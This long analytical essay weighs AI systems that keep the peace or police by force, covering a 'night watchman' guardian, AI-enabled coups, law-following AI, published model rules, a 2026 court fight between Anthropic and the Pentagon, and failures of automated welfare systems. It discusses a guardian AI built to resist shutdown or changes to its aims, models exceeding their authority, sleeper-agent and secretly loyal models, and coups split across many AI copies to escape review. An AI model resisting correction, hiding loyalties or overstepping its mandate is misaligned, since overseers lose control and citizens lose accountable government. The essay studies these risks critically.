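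Blocking rivals might also be violent. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that if AI progresses fairly gradually, the leading system could stop the others only by sabotaging their software and then monitoring everyone to prevent new projects. This could fail or escalate to nuclear war. The post expresses hope that the first people to control such an AI would declare a moratorium, enforce it with minimal force and share the benefits. An agreement between the leading powers would remove some of this danger, though a country left out would have little reason to cooperate.

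The night watchman would also do only "minimally intrusive surveillance". Tanks massing on a border are easy to detect this way. The proposal's guess is that detecting bioterrorism is a little trickier but not that hard in the end, whereas Bostrom's scheme required everyone to wear a camera around their neck. If a dangerous virus requires rare equipment, inspectors can watch the equipment, but if anyone can make one in a kitchen, the night watchman would have to monitor people's kitchens.

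### How the list grows

The post adds that the night watchman should stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. It compares such claims to a hypothetical treaty in 1700 that gave England the whole galaxy outside Earth in exchange for its parts of Canada, when nobody understood what they were giving away. If Singapore bought a share of the universe and sent out probes to settle it, the night watchman would stop the probes. It should also prevent other kinds of permanent lock-in, such as authoritarian governments using AI to entrench themselves. Finally, it should prevent extortion in negotiations, for example if the United States threatened to produce many drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal.

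Each of these duties requires a political judgement. To stop extortion, the AI needs a baseline for telling threats from offers. Drawing Muhammad is legal in the United States, so an American who threatens to do it is threatening something lawful, as is a government that threatens to raise tariffs or end foreign aid. A commenter points out that most negotiating tactics use some leverage. The author admits to having no worked-out account of when claims in space should become legitimate. To prevent entrenched authoritarianism, the AI has to decide which governments are authoritarian, and it may have to judge one that helped build it.

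Bostrom's argument supports a much shorter list of duties. He argues for a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority, for example more than 99% of the population, strongly condemns. Releasing a plague clearly meets that standard. An invasion may not, since many people in the invading country will support it, and early claims to space and hard bargaining surely do not. A designer could test each proposed duty against this standard, but doing so would exclude some duties that the night watchman was meant to have.

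The mandate can also grow without anyone adding to it. The night watchman has to prevent actions that would take away its ability to protect the world, and Goertzel's nanny has a similar duty to prevent technologies that threaten its work. These duties cover rival AI systems, but they might also cover unbreakable encryption, a secret chip factory or a political party that wants to abolish the guardian. The AI would need to be trained to interpret its duty narrowly, as covering only direct attacks on the system. That training might not be enough, because some current models already exceed their authorised scope.

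### Carve-outs and bargaining

Great powers would have to agree to all this, and the author expects them to demand exceptions. Ideally the night watchman would prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but getting China to agree might require a carve-out, which the author would find sad. The post compares such exceptions to the compromises in the US Constitution, including one on the slave trade, and argues that many possible compromises would have been better for the states than no union.

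The enslaved people who suffered under that compromise had no say in it, and the Taiwanese might have no say in this one. The night watchman would also have to interpret the exception. If the United States sent ships to defend Taiwan, the night watchman would have to decide whether they were preventing aggression or committing it. If it stopped the ships, it would be protecting the invasion.

One commenter raises a more general difficulty. Countries negotiate knowing they can go to war as a last resort, so banning war changes what each side can fall back on if talks fail. Suppose country A wants a territory worth 100 that country B holds. A would have a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 in the fighting. War is therefore worth 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 to A and 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 to B. Without a guardian, both sides prefer any peaceful deal that gives A between 50 and 90.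 If the guardian bans war and everyone keeps what they have, B can refuse to give up anything, and A gets nothing.

Few people would feel sorry for A, which gains only from its ability to attack. But A may be a great power, and it could refuse to let anyone build the guardian unless it first got a large share of the territory. Space has no existing holdings to serve as a default, so the powers would also have to agree in advance how to divide it. The commenter thinks they might reach a deal if the gains were large enough, but only by answering many of the hard questions that the night watchman was supposed to postpone.

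The post's answer is that the powers will accept some compromise, which AI systems will help them find, because keeping the peace is so strongly in everyone's interest. That seems plausible when both sides fear destruction. It is less convincing for a country that expects to win the race, at least until its rivals threaten a preemptive attack.

### Changing or retiring the guardian

For unclear cases, the author suggests something like a court, made up of humans, AI systems or both. Alternatively, the AI could simulate a panel of people and do what they would agree on, or work out a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength. Such a bargain would favour strong countries in every dispute. Nobody outside the AI could easily check a simulated panel's verdict, because no real panel would meet.

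The night watchman would resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure agreed in advance. The author thinks this procedure should be difficult and require a consensus of the world's major powers. It should not name the United States or China, since they may not matter in a century. Someone would then have to decide which countries count as major powers, and if the AI decided, it would help determine who could retire it.

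Consensus is also hard to reach. If five major powers each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing to retire the guardian, the chance that all five agree is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten powers, it is about 11%. A single government that benefits can keep the guardian in place, even if it is treating everyone else badly.

One remedy would be an expiry date, after which the night watchman shuts down unless the powers renew it. If renewal had to be unanimous, a single dissenter could end the guardian instead of preserving it. That protects people better against a bad guardian, but countries that expect it to disappear would start to rearm before the expiry date. Requiring a large majority for renewal, with a gradual handover if the vote fails, might be a reasonable compromise.

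The author hopes the night watchman's limited role will avoid lock-in. The night watchman would keep the peace while people decided everything else, including whether to form a world government, which it would allow if nobody was forced to join. Several commenters are unconvinced. One argues that a global monopoly on violence comes alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, whatever its mandate. The worry seems justified as long as the same system interprets the mandate, enforces it and resists being switched off.

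### Softer versions

One of several alternatives in the post is a night watchman that has no weapons and relies on diplomacy. It might warn both sides of a planned attack, propose compromises and verify promises. Keeping it unarmed would remove most of the danger of giving an AI force. This could work between governments that both want to avoid war. It would do little about Bostrom's 8,000 people, who cannot be deterred, though the AI could still report them to the police.

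Several AI systems could also share the work, with one guarding against engineered diseases, another against unsafe AI and a third mediating between countries. Singapore's probes would fall outside the mandate of a system built only to detect dangerous viruses. Or the United States and China could each build a night watchman, with the Chinese one overseeing the United States and its allies and the American one overseeing everyone else. This would suit countries that don't trust a joint system, but it wouldn't settle the Taiwan question, since the two systems could take opposite sides. Turchin thinks a balance between two AI powers would be only partly stable, because each would have an incentive to rush to superintelligence.

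Dividing the powers among separate AI systems looks more promising. One system would propose an action, another would check that the mandate allows it, and a third would carry it out. The check would add little if all three were copies of the same model, because they would probably make the same mistakes. The mandate also needs to be clear. A checker can verify that an army has crossed a border much more reliably than that a trade negotiator has been underhanded, so dividing the powers works best with a short list of clear duties.

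Surveillance could be limited in a similar way. One commenter suggests AI inspectors that search only for weapons that can copy themselves, such as viruses, and report only on those. Their memories would then be wiped, which is impossible with human inspectors. Another commenter replies that people would have little reason to believe such a promise, and that once the searches had set a precedent, governments would be tempted to use them for other purposes. Bostrom suggests designing the system so that it needs permission from several independent bodies to operate, and so that each official sees only the information needed for the job. He thinks this may be technically possible, but leaves open how likely it is to be achieved in practice.

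## Who would command an AI that can use force?

Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system should need permission from several independent bodies to act. This protects people only if the system does nothing without that permission, no matter who gives the order. An AI might obey a ruler's order to break the rules without the persuasion that human guards and soldiers would need.

### The people a ruler needs

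In their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out their policies, and workers to keep the economy going. Some of these people may refuse to fire on a crowd or arrest members of parliament. If AI systems can do all of these jobs, a ruler no longer needs anyone's cooperation, and strikes may no longer put pressure on the ruler.

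Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Suppose instead that the plotter uses 1,000 robots that all run the same model, which has a 1% chance of refusing. The robots will probably all refuse or all obey, so the chance that nobody raises the alarm is about 99%. Real soldiers influence one another, so the chance that none of them refuses is much higher than 1 in 23,000. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but the plotters had to win some people over first.

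Davidson and his co-authors worry about three ways AI could remove this obstacle. One is singular loyalty, where an AI system puts obedience to one person or small group above the law and any public office. A leader could ask for this openly. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to want military robots to obey him. Even if nobody is yet planning a coup, developers might train the robots to follow both him and the law without settling which takes priority when they conflict.

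Loyalties can also be secret. The head of an AI company could tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. An army might then test and buy robots that appear to serve the state. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. *AI-enabled coups* concedes that building a secret loyalty into a prominent model would currently be very difficult, because it takes a lot of technical work that colleagues would notice. Doing so gets easier as AI takes over that work. Detection methods will also improve, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

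The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which a few people have AI systems far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. This could happen because few companies can afford to compete, or because a government merges their projects. It could also result from a sensible precaution, if a company keeps a dangerous model away from terrorists, the public and most of its own staff, so that only a few executives and officials can use it.

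### Routes to a coup and ways to block them

These dangers combine into several routes to power, for which *AI-enabled coups* proposes different safeguards:

| Route | What the plotter needs | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Giving orders | Military AI that puts his commands above the law | No single person controls enough systems to stage a coup |
| Secret loyalties | A hidden loyalty in military AI, or in the AI that designs it | Audits, and several independent suppliers |
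| Hacking | Much better cyber capabilities than the defenders have | Using the best cyber AI to secure critical systems first |
| Secret build-up | AI that can design and make weapons without human workers | Government oversight of weapons development |
| Conventional coup, or gradual removal of checks on a leader | Superior advice and propaganda, or loyal AI officials | Sharing capabilities widely, and no partisan use of government AI |

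A plotter would not need to control the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

To support these rules, developers would train models to refuse to help with coups and have independent groups try to get the models to help anyway. They would also log how people use the models and give auditors access to the training data and the models' internal workings. Security measures would have to work against the company's own senior executives.

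A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors reply that removing some of them would require other people's agreement, and that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. That is plausible for opportunists, but a leader who has planned a coup for years will also have planned how to remove the safeguards.

The whole argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at the relevant tasks, and two of the three dangers also require governments or armies to deploy it widely. In 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought existing systems fell far short of that level. A sceptic could reasonably call the danger remote, but some safeguards, such as new command structures, would take years to set up.

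Another objection is that AI might be better than people at refusing criminal orders. Human soldiers have carried out many such orders, and if developers could train robots to refuse them reliably, replacing soldiers would make coups harder. This seems right, so automating an army does not by itself make a coup more likely. The risk depends on whose orders take priority and who can change that.

Rival AI systems might also keep each other in check. If courts, legislatures and opposition parties all had systems about as good as the president's, his would give him no special advantage. Davidson and his co-authors want capabilities shared for this reason. But a president who commands an AI army can still defeat a parliament whose AI only gives advice, even if that advice is excellent.

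### Losing control without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of government without anyone seizing it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies need people as both workers and customers. If AI does the work, people earn less and companies need them less in both roles.

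A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. It would have less reason to do so, or to listen to them, if it relied on taxes from AI companies instead. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws in ways that increase their profits. Companies that insist on slow human supervision lose business to those that don't.

Suppose a police department lets an AI suggest patrol routes, then choose suspects, then authorise searches, because crime is falling in towns that do this and its own officers cannot keep up. Ten years later a minister is still officially in command of the system, but nobody in the ministry understands it well enough to change what it does. An audit to check whether the AI secretly serves someone would find nothing, because nobody planned this loss of control.

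People could see this coming and vote to stop it while their votes still count, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic pressures spread into politics and weaken people's ability to resist. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. It is also unclear how far governments treat people well because they need workers. Pensioners receive healthcare although they have stopped working, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. But pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to retire, and Norway still needs human labour for almost everything else. These examples suggest that good institutions can survive when the economy doesn't need some people's work, but no country has yet had an economy that needed hardly any workers.

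### A seizure of power presented as protection

Fear makes it easier to give AI too much power. *AI-enabled coups* predicts less scrutiny during a war, pandemic or natural disaster, when a head of state could use emergency powers to deploy AI quickly. In one of its scenarios, a leader uses AI to attack his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and uses the attack to justify declaring an emergency.

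A president who is about to lose an election could announce that an engineered virus has escaped and order an AI police force to close public meetings. He could then postpone the election on the grounds that polling stations would spread the virus, and have the AI confine 40 legislators who he says have been near an infected person. An honest government might give any of these orders in a real epidemic.

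An AI that minimises deaths would be very easy to use this way. Suppose it counts each person it confines as *p* = 0.001 deaths, as in the flood example. Confining the legislators then counts as 0.04 deaths. If the AI believes that this would remove a 1% chance of an outbreak that kills ten people, it expects to save 0.1 lives, so it locks them up. The president can bring this about without changing the AI's goal, because he runs the agencies that supply its data and so can control what it believes about the virus.

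A side constraint against coercion would make the AI better at resisting the president, but probably not if it had an exception for protecting others from infection. A designer could also make the AI suspicious of orders that have no end date or that apply to people who can remove the president, such as legislators, judges and election officials. A real epidemic may require the AI to confine a sick judge, but it is hard to imagine one that requires confining only the judges who have ruled against the president.

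### Obedience or judgement

An AI police force that always obeys would lock up legislators if the leader of a coup ordered it to. It could instead be trained to judge for itself whether an order is part of a coup, but then it would help to decide who governs whenever it thought a coup was under way. It might mistake a lawful state of emergency for a coup, or plotters might trick it into turning on an elected government.

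If a president orders an AI to arrest legislators and it refuses, the legislators stay free and the president stays in office, but if it arrests the president for giving the order, it has removed a government. An AI that may refuse orders but never intervene therefore has much less power than one that may do both. Its power is still considerable, because a country whose whole army runs on one model cannot defend itself if that model refuses to fight.

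People can limit an AI's power to refuse orders if the AI still accepts shutdown and retraining. But then a plotter who controls the developer can retrain it until it obeys. The right to refuse therefore offers little protection unless several independent people must approve any change to the model.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, sets out the main proposal for a middle course between blind obedience and free judgement. It calls for developers to build AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Such an agent refuses illegal orders and also refuses to use illegal means to a legal end. If a minister tells it to find out who is leaking documents, it may search the ministry's own records where the law allows, but it will not break into a journalist's phone.

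O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with an "AI henchman", which is also loyal but treats the law as a risk to manage. A henchman will often obey the law, because a crime could bring its employer a fine or a scandal. The two may be hard to tell apart in ordinary work, but they differ when the henchman expects its employer to get away with the crime. A president who appoints the prosecutors and can pardon his helpers may get away with a lot, so a henchman has the least reason to obey the law where obedience matters most. Officials and the state are also often immune from lawsuits. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore think that anyone who wants to deploy an agent, especially in government, should first have to show that it follows the law.

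They do not insist that the agent follow every law. The core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the rules on compensating people for wrongs) matters most, and they are unsure about the rest. The agent would have legal duties but would not need any rights.

Earlier proposals often had programmers translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about statutes with some reliability. An agent could look up which laws apply, check whether they have changed, work out what they require and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They are also open to letting the agent take some legal risk.

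They also think law is a more legitimate standard for AI than a set of values, at least in a democracy, because voters elect the people who make the laws. That is an advantage over letting a company choose the values, but it depends on the laws being good, clear and agreed on.

### Unjust law, disputed law and rival authorities

Suppose one party dominates parliament and makes it legal to confine members of a minority. An AI that follows the law would confine them. Many human officials would too, but some would deliberately lose the files or warn the families. If the AI gives constitutional rights priority over ordinary statutes, it can refuse to enforce some unjust laws, but not if the party has rewritten the constitution. Developers could add a few moral limits that hold whatever the law permits, such as never helping to imprison people for their ethnicity. Someone at a company would then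 choose those limits, which seems acceptable if the list is very short and public.

Even when the laws are good, it can be unclear whether an order is legal. Suppose the president bases his order to confine the legislators on a statute that no court has interpreted, and the AI estimates a 30% chance that the order is illegal. If the AI accepts that much risk, a plotter with clever lawyers or a clever AI of his own will often be able to use it, but if it accepts almost none, it may refuse to help in a real epidemic. The acceptable risk could depend on the act, so that the AI would deliver vaccines despite a 30% chance that the order is illegal but would refuse to arrest a legislator even if the chance were 5%. The AI could also consult a lawyer, but this helps only if the president didn't choose the lawyer.

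A plotter could also divide a coup into hundreds of small orders and give each to a different copy of the AI, so that no copy has enough information to recognise the coup. *AI-enabled coups* recommends reviewing logs of many sessions together, partly for this reason.

The question is harder still when authorities disagree about who is in charge. Suppose the president claims to have won an election, the legislature declares that he lost, and two courts issue opposite orders. A human army might split, or stay in its barracks while politicians negotiated. If one model runs the army and estimates a 55% chance that the president is right, every robot in the country may obey him. Standing down also favors one side, because it leaves whoever occupies the presidential palace in place.

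The designer could name one court whose rulings the AI will accept. Until that court rules, the AI would keep defending the borders but use no force for either side. This gives the AI a clear rule, but a plotter would know which court to capture first. Neither Davidson et al. nor O'Keefe et al. claim to have solved these cases. Law-following AI looks most useful against a leader who orders an obvious crime, such as shooting peaceful protesters, and least useful against one who changes the law first.

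### What developers tell their models about power

Some of the rules that AI companies already publish for their models concern illegitimate power. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude starts from the same observation as Davidson and his co-authors, that power grabs have traditionally needed many people's help. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such power grabs, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

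The constitution absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. This rule limits Claude's own actions and does not require it to stop others from seizing such control. Claude may refuse an order as a conscientious objector but should not resist legitimate correction or shutdown.

The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on prohibiting certain uses and on ranking instructions by who gives them. OpenAI rules out using its models for persecution, for mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. Its models must comply with applicable laws but should not try to enforce law or morality on their own initiative, for example by whistleblowing. OpenAI's instructions take priority over those from businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions take priority over users' instructions.

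Anthropic's rules leave more to the model's judgement. This gives the model more room for error, but it may help when a power grab is technically legal, because Claude's support for checks on power does not depend on a law requiring them. OpenAI's rules are easier to predict but depend more on the company having foreseen the case. Both companies revise their rules, and Anthropic's cover its general models but not some specialised ones, while the models an army uses may well be specialised.

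### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over who sets the limits on military AI reached the American courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had been using special versions of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

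Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human supervision. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and said unelected executives should not decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group,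 makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designations followed in March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

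In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded a statute aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Anthropic also could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so its two restrictions were only promises in a contract. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth signed the designation. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

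The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

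The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But it held that this second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reposted news report, she held that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

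The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Judge Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse thought it would probably agree to do so (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

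The dispute tests one safeguard against coups. *AI-enabled coups* recommends contract terms that restrict how governments use AI, partly because a government cannot change them on its own. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could drop the company and, if the appeals court's decision stands, blacklist it too. Buying from several suppliers, another recommended safeguard, makes it easier to drop one of them. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

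Law-following AI would have satisfied neither side. It would carry out the mass surveillance that Amodei objected to where the law permits it. It would also refuse orders it judged illegal, even if the Pentagon's lawyers had approved them. Such a refusal could stop an operation already under way, which Anthropic's contract could not do, so Judge Katsas's worry about models shutting down would apply more strongly.

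## What would make an AI's use of force legitimate?

Hegseth objected that nobody had elected Anthropic's executives. The same objection would apply whenever an AI used police powers, since nobody has elected an AI either. The AI could have every skill that policing requires and still have no right to use force.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, who studies the power that algorithms exercise, separates three questions about any use of power: what it is for, how it is used, and who uses it. Suppose a stranger breaks into a sick man's house and forces him to swallow the right medicine. The purpose is good, but the method is bad and the stranger has no authority to do it. Competence mostly helps an AI with the first question, what the power is for.

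### Consent and votes

John Locke thought that governments get their right to rule from the consent of the governed, and that people consent tacitly by living in a country and using its roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that, by this logic, a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Residents of a city with an AI police force would be in much the same position. The AI's skill would not remove the need for their consent, just as a surgeon's skill does not remove the need for a patient's consent.

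But hardly any existing state has the real consent of everyone it governs, so this test counts against human police too. Anyone who accepts human police must therefore rely on something weaker than individual consent, usually a vote.

An AI could pass a democratic test if an elected legislature gave it limited powers and could take them back. The reason the vote should matter is less obvious if the AI makes better decisions. One argument is that a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of picking the better of two policies, the majority picks it about 98% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that this result assumes voters judge independently and are right more often than wrong, and that it could also apply to a panel of experts. The argument also fails against an AI that is right 99% of the time, so anyone who values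 democracy only for its results should let that AI decide.

Steingrüber and Baum find an argument from disagreement more promising. If everyone knew which rules were correct, a ruler could justify coercion by pointing to them. But reasonable people disagree about the rules, and even about whether any are correct, so this justification is incomplete. Giving everyone affected a say is meant to complete it.

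The flood example shows why better forecasts alone can't make force legitimate. An AI might predict almost perfectly how many of the 2,000 residents will die, but it also needs a value for *p*, the number of deaths that count as equal to forcing one person out. Somebody has to choose that value, because it can't be measured, and the residents have a good claim to take part. A vote still doesn't make every choice acceptable, since a majority could set *p* very low for a minority it dislikes.

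### When people do better by obeying

In 1986, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test that suits a competent AI much better. Roughly, one party has authority over a person if treating its directives as binding would help her act on the reasons she already has better than using her own judgment would. If she wants to survive the flood and the AI forecasts floods far better than she does, its order to leave could bind her, even though nobody voted for the AI.

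On this view, authority varies from person to person. A hydrologist who has studied the river for thirty years might do just as well judging for herself, so the same order might not bind her. Raz also excluded matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry and probably whether to climb a dangerous mountain. A competent AI could therefore gain authority to order evacuations without gaining authority to stop a mountaineer from climbing.

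Stephen Darwall objected that a person doesn't gain the right to demand your obedience just because you would do better by following them. A woman who ignores an excellent financial adviser may be foolish, but she hasn't wronged him. This objection seems correct, and it matters more where force is involved. Raz's test explains why a resident might have a duty to obey the AI's order, but having a robot carry her down the stairs when she refuses needs a separate justification.

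### Reasons and a right to challenge them

Lazar uses the term "automatic authorities" for systems that largely determine what people may know and have, and what their options will be. According to Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), Lazar thinks that those who design and deploy such systems owe the public an explanation good enough for a reasonable person to work out whether the power over her is legitimate.

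It may be impossible to get a full account of an AI's decision, either because the model is too complicated for anyone to follow or because the company keeps its workings secret. A court can order the company to open its files, but that won't make a complicated model understandable. Abiri would therefore accept substitutes, such as published principles, plain-language letters giving reasons, and a right to have someone else review the case.

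He groups these measures under three principles:

- Integration: lawmakers or other recognised public bodies set the AI's rules, so that people can see who wrote them.
- Familiarity: the rules and reasons come in a form that ordinary people can find, learn and use to predict what will happen to them.
- Contestation: anyone affected can get a prompt, impartial review and a remedy that repairs the harm.

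For contestation, Abiri wants short published deadlines, reviewers with guaranteed access to the records, and no rule that silence means the appeal has failed.

These principles suit decisions that a reviewer can reverse, such as those about benefits or online posts. They are harder to apply to force, because an appeal can release an innocent woman from a cell but can't undo the night she spent there, and it can't help someone the AI has killed. So the less reversible the act, the more of the review has to happen before it. A language model can also write a convincing letter of reasons that has little to do with how it reached its decision, so reviewers would do better to check the facts in the letter than to judge how reasonable it sounds.

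Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its use is rightful, rather than a right to rule. That helps predict whether people will cooperate, but people can believe this about a bad ruler too. Abiri cites a study in which the forms of law, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made Chinese respondents see online censorship as more legitimate. A persuasive AI could produce the same belief without deserving it. Abiri recognises part of this danger, warning of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish rules and hold consultations that don't constrain what they do.

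Lazar also notes that fair procedures cannot answer every doubt. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, may improve how Meta moderates speech (Lazar's "how" question), but it can't justify Meta having so much power over speech (his "who" question).

### Robodebt

Governments have already tried these ideas on a small scale, with systems far simpler than current AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't supply old payslips, the system divided the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

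Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system applies that average to every fortnight in which she truthfully reported no income and issues a demand for repayment, which she then has to prove wrong.

Officials had investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand. Automation raised this to as many as 20,000 a week. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

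Some people challenged the debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, few other recipients heard about them. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

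The software worked as officials had designed it. They chose to treat an average as proof and to make recipients disprove it, even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this might be unlawful. An elected government ran the scheme, but no statute authorised the averaging, so it failed the democratic test as well as Raz's. Recipients could appeal, which helped individuals but left the rule in place. Abiri's proposal that appeals should feed back into the rules addresses this failure.

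### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors in their claims for childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

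The model only picked people for inspection. The ruinous debts came afterwards, from an all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parent who had received €10,000 but failed to pay €200 of her own share of the childcare costs could have to repay all of it. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency the parents used, and they refused many people a repayment plan. Families lost savings and homes. According to Statistics Netherlands, the authorities placed 1,115 children of affected parents outside their homes between 2015 and 2020, though we can't tell from this count how many of those placements the debts caused.

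The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed that many clients of one agency had lost their benefits at the same time. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, and journalists and two persistent members of parliament uncovered much of the rest. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. After a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", the government resigned in January 2021. It promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, but many waited years for a full settlement.

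This case is more troubling for defenders of democratic authorisation. Parliament had passed the law, the courts had approved the harsh reading of it, and the inquiry blamed all three branches of government. A law-following AI would probably have collected the debts too. A more accurate model wouldn't have helped much, because it would have flagged more parents with small errors, and they would have been ruined as well.

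### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and, from October 2013, let software called MiDAS decide who had committed fraud. When an employer's records differed from a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer checked. If she didn't reply in time, it could find her guilty of fraud without any official reviewing the case. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread income evenly over weeks in which the person hadn't worked.

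The state demanded the benefits back along with a penalty of up to four times their value, plus interest. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds. Lawyers who represented them saw the pattern, and a federal lawsuit followed in 2015. The agency then reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years:

| How the agency had decided | Cases | Wrong findings of fraud |
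|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan stopped letting the software decide fraud cases on its own and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court let claimants sue for damages over the violation of their right to due process, and the state settled that case for $20 million.

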